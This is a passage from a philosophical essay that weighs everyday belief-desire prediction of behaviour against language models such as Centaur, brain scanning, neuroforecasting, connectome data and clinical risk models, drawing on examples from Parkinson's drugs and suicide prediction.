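*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the possibility that Centaur predicts well without making proper use of information about the task. A model could, for example, predict "left" because a participant has kept choosing the left-hand option, without using any information about what the options are. This would work while the habit lasted but fail if a change in the payoffs gave the participant a reason to switch. Centaur's success with the altered tasks is evidence against a crude version of this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Centaur was given participants' earlier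 choices in those tasks too.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported on another study, which suggested that Centaur was mostly good at memorising patterns. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the study but had not heard back when the article appeared.

This kind of improvement doesn't always require a large language model. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) studied people choosing repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. The standard model, which has only a few adjustable numbers, typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 58%. The best of seven neural networks gave them 65%, so some of what the standard model treated as noise followed a pattern. In other tasks, a simple model already captures nearly all of the pattern. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) studied people judging which of two cages a sample of balls had come from.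 A model with four adjustable numbers predicted their answers about as well as neural networks with far more.

### Forecasting experiments and lives

Language models can also forecast the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected social science experiments from a US survey programme and from "mega-studies", which test many treatments at once. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model a full description of what participants saw in two versions of an experiment from this collection, then asked which version would produce the higher average response. They wanted to know whether a model's answers to 16 related questions were consistent with each other, which is separate from whether its forecasts were right.

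Such a forecast needs no new participants, so it could be a cheap way to choose which experiments to run. It is also a coarse prediction about an average, like the students' forecasts of how many others would buy a daffodil. To find out what the model adds, researchers need people to forecast the same experiments. They also need results that appeared after the model's training, since the model may otherwise reproduce answers from its training data.

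Predicting what will happen to a particular person years later is much harder. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, research teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out from thousands of variables about them and their families. Even the most complex methods were barely more accurate than a simple baseline that used only a few variables.

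This result has at least two possible explanations. With so many variables, the complex methods may have overfitted, in which case a larger study would help. Alternatively, much of what shapes a child's life may happen after the researchers have collected their data, such as a parent losing a job or the child meeting an unusually good teacher. In that case, no amount of information about the past would make the predictions accurate.

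### Where extra data improve predictions

| What researchers predicted | Cheap baseline | Finer method | Data behind the finer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two gambles most people choose | Expected utility, 81.4% correct | Unrestricted network, 84.8% | Choices on about 9,000 problems |
| What share of people choose each gamble | Expected utility, typical miss of 14.9 points | Mixture of theories, 10.7 points | The same |
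| The same, with little data | Prospect theory, 14 points | BEAST, 10 points | Choices on 210 problems |
| A participant's next response in an experiment | Specialised models, typical probability of 57% | Centaur, 64% | About 10 million choices and a trained language model |
| How a child's life turns out | A few variables | Barely better | Thousands of variables about each family |

These models generally predict modestly better than the simple baselines, mainly when the question is detailed and the new cases resemble the old ones. Data on a person's earlier choices help predict that person's next choice, which data on crowds predict poorly. A better theory can improve predictions as much as a great deal more data can. BEAST, using 210 problems, improved on prospect theory by about as much as the mixture of theories, using 9,000, improved on expected utility.

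The third premise is only partly right about cost. Collecting ten million choices is expensive, but other researchers can reuse the data, and five days on one graphics processor costs a laboratory little. Such a model is harder to use outside the laboratory, where nobody has written down the options, the payoffs and what the person did last time. The host waiting for Fodor at the airport would have to describe the whole situation to Centaur in words, using folk psychology to decide which facts to include.

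## What brain data add and what they cost

The models in the last section need someone to describe the situation in words. A brain scanner measures the person directly, so it might pick up something about what they will do that nobody, including them, has put into words. The third premise of the trade-off argument implies that such measurements improve predictions but cost a lot. Researchers can check this for present neuroscience, but they can only estimate the accuracy and cost of the finished neuroscience that Dennett and Churchland argue about, because it doesn't exist.

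Most of the studies here use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the oxygen in the brain's blood. The signal is delayed because blood oxygen changes a few seconds after neurons become active. It is also coarse because the scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each usually containing at least 100,000 neurons, according to Eronen and Bringmann in *On worms, mirror neurons and explaining human behavior*.

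### Predicting a button press

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) examines a decision that beliefs and desires don't help predict. People lay in a scanner and watched a letter that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they made up their minds. In about nine cases out of ten, the reported decision came within a second of the press.

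The researchers trained a computer program on nine five-minute sessions with each person to learn which patterns of brain activity came before left and right presses, then tested it on a tenth session. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted the choice better than chance seven seconds before the person reported making it. Because the blood signal lags behind brain activity, the relevant activity may have come up to ten seconds before the reported choice.

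*How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?* (Lages and Jaworska, 2012) reports that brain scans predicted people's choices with about 60% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. This equals a correlation of 0.2 between prediction and choice, compared with 0.53 for people's stated intentions in the studies described earlier. Someone who used the scanner to bet at even odds would gain an average of 20% of the stake per bet.

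A better scanner did not make the predictions more accurate. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with voxels one millimetre across instead of three, so each had a 27th of the volume. Accuracy reached 57% at most. They scanned only the front of the brain and analysed data from 11 people, so the study doesn't cleanly test how much extra resolution helps.

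Lages and Jaworska then got the same result much more cheaply, without a scanner. They gave the task to 20 students and predicted each button press from the one before it. People are bad at behaving randomly, and some tend to switch buttons while others tend to repeat. Soon and colleagues had scanned only volunteers who used both buttons about equally. Among the 12 students who met that standard, the previous press predicted the next one 61.6% of the time. Among 19 of the 20 students, the figure was 55.4%, which could have been luck.

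The scanner may therefore have been detecting traces of the previous press. Bode and colleagues argue against this because their participants waited nearly 30 seconds between presses on average, and the predictive pattern was absent early in the wait and appeared later, whereas a leftover trace should fade. Lages and Jaworska accept that their result doesn't refute the brain finding, but they think some activity from earlier presses could still have carried over because the gaps between presses were irregular. Either way, a record of the last button press predicted the next one about as well as the scan did.

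### Health messages and later behaviour

Brain data have more to offer when people's own forecasts are poor. Falk, Berkman and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting persuasion-induced behavior change from the brain*, scanned people while they received persuasive messages and then recorded how their sunscreen use changed over the following week. The participants were 20 people who did not use sunscreen every day (Medical Xpress, 2010).

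Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex correlated with the change in behaviour (r = 0.49). In tests on data left out of the fitting, this activity accounted for an average of 23% of the variation, beyond what people's stated attitudes and intentions could predict. That is nearly as much as intentions themselves usually account for.

With 20 people, however, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.77, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

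Later work makes chance an unlikely explanation. *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025) pooled the raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, with 572 people and 739 messages. Activity linked to reward and to thinking about other people was associated with more effective messages, both among the people scanned and in large groups who were not scanned. In the large groups, it added information that the scanned people's own reports did not contain. One reason may be that, as *Time-evolving dynamics in brain networks forecast responses to health messaging* (2018) notes, prefrontal activity associated with later behaviour change is often uncorrelated with what people say they intend.

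The same brain response may predict different behaviour in different people. *Baseline physical activity moderates brain-behaviour relationships in response to framed health messages* (Ahn, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) pooled four studies in which 240 people wore devices that recorded their movement. How brain responses to the messages related to later exercise depended on how active people already were. Anyone using a scan to predict exercise would therefore also need to know about the person's habits, which is the kind of information people already use in everyday prediction.

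### Forecasting what a crowd will do

The most surprising results come from neuroforecasting, which uses the brain activity of a small group to forecast the behaviour of a much larger one. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned the brains of 30 people as they chose whether to contribute to each of 36 documentary films seeking money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Participants saw a picture and a short description of each film before choosing. Each had $5 to spend, and the researchers carried out one of their choices, picked at random. After the scan, participants rated how much they liked each film and how likely it was to reach its funding target.

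Weeks later, 18 of the 36 films had reached their targets. The researchers compared how well different data predicted the participants' choices and the films' success. They also ran a second study with 32 people and 36 new films.

| What the data had to predict | Ratings and choices | Activity in selected brain regions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a participant chose to fund a film | 86.4% (ratings only) | 57.8% | 85.7% |
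| Whether the film reached its target | 52.9% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| Whether it reached its target, second study | 55.8% | 61.1% | 59.3% |

The ratings predicted individual choices far better than the brain data did, and combining the two brought no improvement. The comparison unfairly favours the ratings, because people gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choices. Even so, asking a particular person is the better way to predict whether they will back a film.

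Brain activity, however, predicted the films' success on the internet slightly better than the participants' choices and ratings, which did no better than chance. In the first study, a program that used activity from the whole brain was right about 24 of the 36 films (67%).

A comparison with a still simpler method makes this less impressive, because it shows that the participants' choices were a weak baseline. In the first study, a third of the films used a picture of a face, a third a place and a third text, and 83%, 17% and 50% of them, respectively, reached their targets. Someone who backed every film with a face, rejected every film with a place and tossed a coin for the rest would have been right about 72% of the time, without scanning anybody. However, nobody proposed this rule in advance, and it might fail on other films. Genevsky and colleagues also report that the brain result remained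 after they allowed for the type of picture.

Why would someone's brain forecast a market better than the choice it produces? In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) suggest that the value a person places on an option has two parts:

value to a person = part shared with other people + part peculiar to that person

They think that an early emotional response, seen in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, mostly reflects the shared part. The peculiar part enters later, as the person weighs the option against their own memories and circumstances, and the final choice mixes the two. Averaging over 30 people cancels out much of what is peculiar to each, but not tastes that all 30 have in common and the market lacks, as might happen if they were all students.

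If this explanation is right, choices should forecast well only when the scanned group resembles the market, while the early response should forecast well either way. To test this, the researchers reused brain data from two earlier experiments and collected new choices online, from 2,956 people for the crowdfunding projects and 992 for a set of videos. They compared the quarter of each online sample most like the scanned group, on traits such as age and income, with the quarter least like it.

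For crowdfunding, the scanned group's choices accounted for 19% of the variation in how popular projects were with the quarter of online volunteers most similar to the group, and for 8% with the least similar quarter, which was not statistically significant. Models based on brain activity accounted for 21% and 23%, respectively. For the videos, the group's choices did not forecast popularity with either quarter, while the brain models accounted for 19% and 23%. The pattern fits the theory, but the outcome was the volunteers' preferences, which correlated only weakly with the real markets (0.12 for crowdfunding and 0.24 for videos).

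Researchers have also tried neuroforecasting on songs, advertisements, small loans and news summaries, according to *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (2021). In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* (2020), anti-smoking banners that produced brain responses typical of negative emotion and vivid imagery got fewer clicks in a national campaign. Such a forecast could save a health agency from paying for a banner that alarms people without getting them to act. However, published successes don't show how often neuroforecasting works, because failed forecasts are less likely to be published.

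The price is modest for an organisation. Genevsky and colleagues estimate that scanning 20 to 25 people is enough for forecasts of this kind. If a session costs $500, that is about $12,500 at most, which a film studio could easily justify for a slightly better forecast on a large investment. The same money would pay 6,250 people $2 each to answer a question online, so scans are worth buying only if they predict better than a large survey of the right people, which is a much harder test than predicting better than the 30 participants' own choices.

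### Why small effects need large samples

Predicting how one person differs from another is harder. In brain-wide association studies, researchers look for features of the brain, such as the strength of connections between regions, that correlate with measures such as test scores or symptoms. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues reported in Nature that these studies need thousands of participants to give reproducible results, because the effects are small.

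The table gives the number of people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting each correlation at the usual 5% significance level. The last column shows how often a prediction with that correlation would be right if two outcomes were equally common.

| True correlation | People needed | Hit rate, where guessing gives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 783 | 55% |
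| 0.05 | about 3,100 | 52.5% |

These figures are for one brain feature chosen in advance. A researcher who tests 1,000 features needs a stricter significance threshold, because many would pass the usual one by chance. With the standard correction, the sample needed to detect a correlation of 0.1 rises from 783 people to about 2,400.

Significant results from small studies also tend to be too large. With 25 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.4 to count as significant. If the true value is 0.1, every significant result in the right direction will be at least about four times too large. The threshold for 20 people is 0.44, so Falk's result of 0.49 only just passed it. Falk and colleagues chose their brain region beforehand, which avoids the problem of testing many features, but their result could still be exaggerated because the sample was small.

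A larger sample makes the estimate more trustworthy but doesn't make the brain feature a better predictor. After scanning 783 people to confirm a correlation of 0.1, a researcher could use it to predict a new person's outcome correctly 55% of the time. Combining many features can do better, and much of the response to Marek's paper was about this. Tamas Spisak, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager argued in Nature in 2023 that studies that do this can be reproducible with moderate samples. Monica Rosenberg and Emily Finn argued that researchers can establish reliable links without thousands of people, for instance by collecting more data from each person.

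Collecting more data per person requires longer scans, which cost money that could pay for more people. Suppose recruiting and testing someone costs $500 and scanning costs $10 a minute. Suppose also that the true correlation is 0.2, but measurement error in a ten-minute scan reduces it to 0.14. Tripling the scan's length averages out some of the error and raises the correlation to 0.17.

| Scan length | Correlation observed | People needed | Total cost |
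|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.14 | 390 | $234,000 |
| 30 minutes | 0.17 | 260 | $208,000 |
| 60 minutes | 0.19 | 227 | $250,000 |

With these invented prices, the half-hour scan is the cheapest. In a 2025 Nature paper, Leon Ooi and colleagues studied the same trade-off with real datasets and found that longer scans can improve predictions and reduce costs. Better planning can lower the price, but it can't raise a correlation above its true value, which in this example would leave predictions right at most 60% of the time.

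### What a wiring map leaves out

None of this shows that a complete neuroscience would predict badly. An fMRI voxel combines signals from 100,000 neurons or more, while the Martian in Dennett's story could see every one. An animal whose nervous system is small enough to map in full is a better guide to what complete knowledge might offer.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 5,000 connections. Biologists know its genome and its complete wiring, and they can switch individual neurons on with light. Yet Eronen and Bringmann report that nobody can reliably predict the worm's behaviour from its nervous system. Models built from videos of how worms move predict it more reliably and with less effort. Even a rule of thumb predicts behaviour fairly well: a worm with plenty of food tends to stay put, and one that has run out tends to search.

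The wiring map falls short partly because the same connections can have different effects at different times. Neurons release chemicals that change how other neurons respond. Activity in the neuron AIA, for example, can accompany either moving forward or staying in one place, depending on whether the worm can smell food. The map doesn't record which chemicals are present.

The Martian, however, knows the chemistry as well as the wiring. The worm shows that wiring alone is not enough to predict behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about a complete physical description. Still, what looked like complete data on a very simple animal turned out to be only part of what a predictor needs, so it is easy to underestimate how much data and work prediction requires.

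A wiring diagram can be more useful than it has been for the worm. The brain of a fruit fly larva has about 3,000 neurons and more than 500,000 connections, and an adult fly's brain has around 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the adult fly's wiring to build a computer model in which each neuron follows the same simple rule. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. This is a success for the physical approach, but predicting which neurons take part in a simple response is much easier than predicting what a fly will do next in a kitchen full of smells.

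Eronen and Bringmann think people are far harder to predict, since a human brain has about 85 billion neurons, some 280 million times as many as the worm has. But having many parts doesn't by itself make something unpredictable. They point out that a litre of oxygen contains about 2 × 10²² molecules, and physicists predict its behaviour from pressure, volume and temperature without tracking any of them. Neuroscientists might find similar summary quantities for the brain, and accurate predictions would then take much less measurement and computation.

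Their better argument is that averages work well for a gas because all oxygen molecules behave alike, whereas each neuron has its own history and connections. The behaviour of a whole brain may depend on these individual details, in which case no short summary in terms of neurons would be adequate. They add that if good summary quantities exist, they may be psychological ones. Neuroscience would then have arrived indirectly at an improved version of beliefs and desires.

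They also argue that a predictor who looks only at the brain misses norms, such as the rule that drivers stop at a red light. This seems too strong, because a norm that affects what a driver does must have left some trace in the driver's brain. But finding that trace among billions of neurons would be far harder than knowing the rule.

### The data in one brain

A rough calculation indicates how much data it would take to follow every neuron. Eronen and Bringmann state that most human neurons connect to thousands or tens of thousands of others. A cautious range of 1,000 to 10,000 connections for each of 85 billion neurons gives 85 trillion to 850 trillion connections in total. For each connection, specifying one neuron out of 85 billion takes 37 bits, and recording the connection's strength on a scale of 256 steps takes another 8 bits.

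| What the predictor records | Assumption | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| One overheard sentence | 100 characters, one byte each | 100 bytes |
| How active each neuron is now | One byte per neuron | 85 gigabytes |
| All connections, at 1,000 per neuron | 45 bits each | about 480 terabytes |
| All connections, at 10,000 per neuron | 45 bits each | about 4,800 terabytes |

Even at the lower figure, the full description is nearly 5 trillion times as large as one of the sentences that the Earthling overheard in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sentence is useful only to a listener who already knows about bosses and dinners. If we also leave the Martian's background knowledge out of the count, it could treat the connections as known and record only the current activity, which would still be 850 million times as large as the sentence. The connections also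 change as people learn, so an old map of them would gradually go out of date.

The relevant brain would also be hard to reach, because Mrs Gardner was in the kitchen and the person who was going to buy the wine was on the other end of the phone. Even a perfect record of the caller's brain would not include the traffic on the way home, which the Martian had to compute separately.

The 480 terabytes of data would fit on a few dozen hard drives, but collecting them would be much harder. Scientists trace a brain's complete wiring by cutting dead tissue into extremely thin slices and photographing them, so the map cannot be used to predict what the brain's owner will do next. One worm's map serves reasonably well for other worms because they are built so much alike, but two people's brains differ in detail. Developers of an artificial neural network, by contrast, already have a record of every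 connection.

The amount of computation needed depends on how much detail matters. Suppose that a neuron sends a signal once a second on average, and that passing a signal across one connection takes one operation. Simulating one second of brain activity then takes between 85 trillion and 850 trillion operations. A computer that did a trillion operations a second would need at least 85 hours to predict what someone will do in an hour's time, which would be days too late for the Gardners' dinner. A computer a thousand times faster could finish before the guests arrived.

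If the chemistry at each connection also matters, the simulation might need 100 operations per connection, repeated 10,000 times a second, which multiplies the work by a million. Even a machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers, would again take at least 85 hours. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to what accurate prediction requires, but the worm's chemical signals suggest that the lower one leaves out something important.

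### How much of the premise rests on measurement

Brain data can improve forecasts of crowds and of health behaviour, usually by modest amounts, but they cost far more per person than asking a question. In the crowdfunding study, which compared the two directly, adding brain data to what people said about their own choices did not improve predictions of those choices. The third premise assumes that the more expensive method is also more accurate. For the choices of individuals, which folk psychology mostly deals with, that overstates what present neuroscience can do. Medicine is an exception, because a scan can reveal an injury that the patient doesn't know about.

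The claims about a finished neuroscience are extrapolations. It would plausibly make fewer errors than folk psychology if behaviour depends on the physical state of the brain and its surroundings, but nobody has shown this even for a worm. The claim that it would need vastly more resources is well supported only if it has to track neurons one by one. Dennett's confidence that physical prediction will always be intractable depends on the same condition. Neuroscientists would not have to track each neuron if they discovered a few quantities that summarise the activity of many neurons, as temperature and pressure do for the molecules in a gas. If those quantities were also easy to measure in a living brain, predictions based on them could compete with everyday prediction.

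## When the finer method is worth its price

The fourth premise of the trade-off argument is that a finer method's extra accuracy is usually not worth the extra resources it requires. Churchland argues that a completed neuroscience may replace folk psychology, without mentioning the resources it would require.

### Churchland's case against folk psychology

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

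1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, so it could be false.
2. It explains little or nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness and learning.
3. It has hardly improved in more than two thousand years.
4. It does not fit the sciences that increasingly explain human beings.
5. So a completed neuroscience may well replace it.

Churchland defends the claim that folk psychology is a theory by comparing it with physics. Physics describes an object as having a mass of *n* kilograms, where *n* stands for a number, and its laws relate such numbers. Folk psychology describes a person as believing or hoping that *p*, where *p* stands for a statement, and its laws relate such statements. For example, anyone who hopes that *p* and then discovers that *p* will be pleased that *p*. This law, like a law of physics, could turn out to be wrong.

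Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, thinks the poor match between everyday mental categories and the brain's organisation doesn't count against folk psychology. One area of the left hemisphere, for instance, takes part in reading words, classifying animals and processing what people see and touch. But people use folk psychology to interpret the coarse behaviour of whole persons, he argues, and not to describe neural mechanisms, as neuroscience does. If he is right, brain anatomy can't refute folk psychology, but another method could still predict the same behaviour better.

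People who predict behaviour by simulation may not be using a theory at all. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that the argument that mental states such as beliefs might not exist doesn't need people to have a theory. It needs only the weaker assumption that people have concepts such as belief, and that these concepts attribute properties to mental states.

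Churchland's list of what folk psychology fails to explain also includes creative imagination, perceptual illusions and the ability to catch a ball on the run. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, answer that nobody can tell in advance which facts a single theory ought to explain. Critics of Lavoisier's chemistry complained that it explained how substances combine but not why metals shine. A theory of why people act may likewise have nothing to do with sleep. This answer is good for sleep and ball-catching but weaker for mental illness, which often changes what people do.

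Churchland writes that folk psychology has made little progress, since people explain behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. He adds that it has retreated, since people no longer explain the wind by its anger or the river by its generosity. Horgan and Woodward reply that it has improved. Europeans of the 18th and 19th centuries probably relied more on fixed character to explain conduct, while people now give more weight to situations and unconscious motives. In any case, an old belief need not be false, since people have known for thousands of years that a rock can shatter a pot.

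It may even count as progress that people stopped applying folk psychology to rivers, because they learned where it fails. But Milgram's forecasters still gave far too little weight to the situation and expected almost nobody to obey.

Churchland thinks folk psychology's worst failing is how poorly it fits with the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience give a single account of human beings, and he sees no prospect of translating beliefs into its terms. Horgan and Woodward agree that a neat translation is unlikely, but deny that folk psychology must therefore be false. They cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that each individual mental event is a brain event, although no strict laws link kinds of mental event to kinds of brain event. The belief that it is raining might be different patterns of brain activity in two people and still make both take umbrellas.

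Churchland is suspicious of defences that make folk psychology independent of physical detail, because alchemists could have defended their bad theory in the same way. They explained the properties of metals by spirits such as "mercury". When chemistry arrived, they could have said that having the spirit of mercury just meant being shiny and melting when heated, whatever the atoms were doing. However, chemistry gave far better predictions than alchemy, and neuroscience has not yet made a comparable improvement on folk psychology for most everyday behaviour.

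Some critics say that the argument refutes itself, because nobody can assert that there are no beliefs without believing it. Churchland replies that this assumes the theory in dispute. By the same reasoning, a 17th-century critic could have dismissed anyone who denied that vital spirit exists by saying that a speaker without it would be dead.

Churchland cautiously concludes that replacing folk psychology is a possibility to take seriously. Even if science drops the concept of belief, people could reasonably go on using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such concepts to "weed". Weeds certainly exist, and gardeners find the category useful, but botanists have no use for it. Tümkaya reads eliminative materialism mainly as advice to redesign concepts in light of successful science, which need not mean banning the old ones from daily life. Churchland accepts that everyday practice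 might not change, though he can imagine people learning the new science so well that they use it "even in the marketplace".

### What Dennett's reply concedes

Dennett replies that a complete description of the brain would predict more but could be too cumbersome to use. This defends folk psychology only as easier to use, and it compares only the two extremes, a simple pattern and a complete bit map. Churchland imagines a science between them, which would describe brain states as shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. Nobody could specify them exactly, but approximations would predict behaviour very well, at least in the short term. Such a theory might be both accurate and easy to use, in which case Dennett's objection would not apply.

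Nobody has such a theory, and Dennett calls the expectation of one a hunch. His doubt that anyone will find a better *general-purpose* method fits the evidence so far. BEAST, for example, applies only to choices between gambles. If researchers develop other theories of this kind one subject at a time, people could use each where it works and folk psychology everywhere else.

### The most that a better prediction could be worth

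The cost rule given earlier also limits what anyone should pay for a finer method. No method can prevent more errors than the everyday one makes. If everyday prediction has an error rate of *e*₁ and each error does harm *L*, then even a perfect method is worth at most this much extra per prediction:

maximum extra price = *e*₁ × *L*

Suppose someone bets $10 that a person will duck when a brick flies at them, and that such bets lose one time in 50. Perfect predictions would save an average of 20 cents per bet, which is less than it costs to switch on a brain scanner. The prediction would also have to be ready before the brick arrives, which takes two-thirds of a second if the brick is thrown from ten metres away at 15 metres per second.

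The everyday method is clearly the better choice here, though beliefs and desires add little to the rule that people duck when a brick comes at them. They matter if the person is looking the other way and doesn't know about the brick, but an observer can see that at a glance.

### Gambling and a drug for Parkinson's disease

In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that act like dopamine in the brain. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders, because the person fails to resist an urge to do something harmful.

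Character can be misleading in such cases. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports that people with Parkinson's disease are usually described as industrious, punctual and cautious, with little taste for novelty. A family that has watched a man save carefully for thirty years has no reason to expect him to gamble. He also has reasons not to, since he knows the odds and wants to keep his house.

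His prescription is a better warning sign. The medical news service MDedge reported on Daniel Weintraub and colleagues' international study of 3,090 patients. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison among 470 patients in Luxembourg.

| Study and behaviour | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Weintraub, any of four disorders | 17% | 7% |
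| Weintraub, pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Binck, any impulse control disorder | 15.4% | 6.9% |

These figures count people who had a disorder when examined, and the share who develop one at some point is higher. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed patients, many of them on agonists, and estimated that about 46% developed a disorder within five years. Disorders were about four times as common among patients who had ever taken an agonist as among those who never had, though this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 1.8 to 10.1.

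Doctors don't prescribe agonists at random, so a difference in rates could have another cause. But Corvol and colleagues also found that disorders were more common with higher doses and longer treatment, and gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drug. Both findings suggest the drug is responsible. *Parkinson's Disease*, a study of impulsivity in these patients, reports that people who take agonists for other conditions are also at high risk.

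Even so, knowing that patients take the drug isn't enough to predict which of them will gamble. In Weintraub's study, 96.5% of the patients on agonists were not pathological gamblers, so a prediction that a particular patient will become one would usually be wrong. Character also matters. In the Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, patients with these disorders or other compulsive behaviours were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they became ill. According to *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson and RBD* (2019), mood and support from other people affect how severe the behaviour becomes.

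Pharmacology is still worth using because it improves the estimate of risk at almost no cost. Someone only has to read the prescription, warn the patient and family, and ask from time to time about money and habits. If this cost $20 per patient (an invented figure), checking 1,000 patients would cost $20,000. If 35 of them were gambling, the checks would pay for themselves if early detection saved more than about $571 per case on average. Severe cases can end in bankruptcy or divorce, so the saving could be much larger.

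Belief-desire prediction is still useful after the gambling starts. A man with a strong urge to gamble and no money will probably try to borrow some, and may hide the bank statements. The family went wrong by making the usual assumptions about his desires, which the drug has changed.

### Ella and the prediction of suicide

In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones both use the intentional stance to predict Ella's behaviour. They ascribe broadly similar beliefs and desires to her but differ on some points, and each predicts her behaviour well in the long run. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones disagrees.

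Dennett argues that if she does, this won't necessarily show that Brown had the better interpretation, because Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which man has described her real beliefs.

For anyone trying to help Ella, missing a suicide risk is far worse than guessing wrong about dinner. But one correct prediction is poor evidence that Brown is good at recognising this danger. Testing that would require comparing many such predictions with what happened.

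Dennett suggests that someone looking more closely at the details might have detected Ella's decision earlier, but only by moving from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance. Research so far gives little support to this idea. In a 2017 review in Psychological Bulletin, Joseph Franklin and colleagues examined fifty years of studies of risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. They found that predictions were only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time. Biological measures were no clear exception.

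Clinicians also find these predictions hard. In 2010 Matthew Nock and colleagues gave patients in a psychiatric emergency department a short reaction-time test of how closely they associated themselves with death. The test predicted suicide attempts over the next six months better than either the patients or their clinicians did. It is cheap and needs no brain scan, so it is the kind of middle-level method that Dennett's reply allows for. But a single study of one department's patients is not enough to rely on.

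Most of the studies Franklin reviewed tested one risk factor at a time. Newer statistical models combine many facts from health records. In 2019 Bradley Belsher and colleagues reported in JAMA Psychiatry that such models often classified people well overall, yet very few of those they identified as high-risk went on to die by suicide. In 2025 Matthew Spittal and colleagues concluded in PLOS Medicine that machine-learning models were still not accurate enough for screening or deciding who should receive help.

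Much of the difficulty comes from how rare suicide is. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of the people who will die by suicide within a year, and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The table gives the results for 100,000 people.

| Share who die by suicide | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 53% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 92.5% |
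| 0.1% | 80 | 9,990 | 99.2% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 9,999 | 99.9% |

The model is equally good in every row. In most countries the yearly rate in the general population is well below 0.1%, so nearly all the alarms would be false. When the rate is 0.1%, the model is correct for about 90% of people, while always predicting "no" is correct for about 99.9%. Overall accuracy is the wrong way to compare them, because always predicting "no" never identifies anyone who needs help.

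Whether the model is worth using depends on how services respond to the people it flags. If a supportive phone call prevented one in ten of the deaths among people it correctly flags, about 10,000 calls would save eight lives at a suicide rate of 0.1%. Most health services would consider that well worth the money. If the response were a compulsory stay in hospital, nearly 10,000 people would lose their freedom because of a false alarm. The model would also miss 20 of the 100 people who will die, so a low score is no reason to withhold help from someone who says they are thinking about suicide.

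### Dropping a level

The fourth premise holds for predictions like the one about the brick, but where an error could do great harm, a finer method can be worth a high price if it works. It therefore makes sense to predict from people's reasons by default, watch for signs that this has stopped working, and then drop a level by looking for a cause in the person's body or brain. Several signs are worth watching for:

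- The surprises all go the same way. If a man repeatedly spends more than anyone expected, the errors probably follow a pattern that the predictor has missed.
- Each new explanation needs a stranger belief than the last. Dennett treats this as a way of showing that an interpretation is wrong.
- Information and incentives no longer make a difference. The man goes on gambling after he has seen exactly how much he has lost.
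- He keeps doing what he sincerely says he wants to stop doing.
- The change began soon after a physical one, such as a new drug, a higher dose or a head injury.

None of these proves that something is wrong with the brain. The man may be spending more because he has fallen in love or is secretly paying off a debt, so it makes sense to ask him first. If his answers don't explain it, it is often enough to go one level down. His family can check the prescription and ask his doctor about changing it, without anyone tracing the activity of his neurons. If the urge fades when he stops taking the drug, they can go back to predicting from his character.

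Waiting for signs can be expensive, because a patient's savings may be gone before anyone notices a pattern. When people know about a risk in advance, as with dopamine agonists, they should start checking before anything goes wrong and continue throughout treatment. Suicide may come without a clear sign, and no lower-level method yet forecasts it reliably, so asking people directly and offering help widely is better than waiting for a confident prediction.

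## Whether accurate prediction requires a description of the mechanism

When predictions from someone's reasons keep failing, it can help to look for a cause in the person's body or brain. It is natural to think that when such predictions succeed, they do so because beliefs and desires really are at work inside the person, much as people ordinarily suppose. Fodor argues for this conclusion in three steps:

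1. Folk psychology predicts behaviour well.
2. The best explanation is that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour in roughly the way people ordinarily suppose.
3. So folk psychology describes, at least roughly, the mechanism that produces behaviour.

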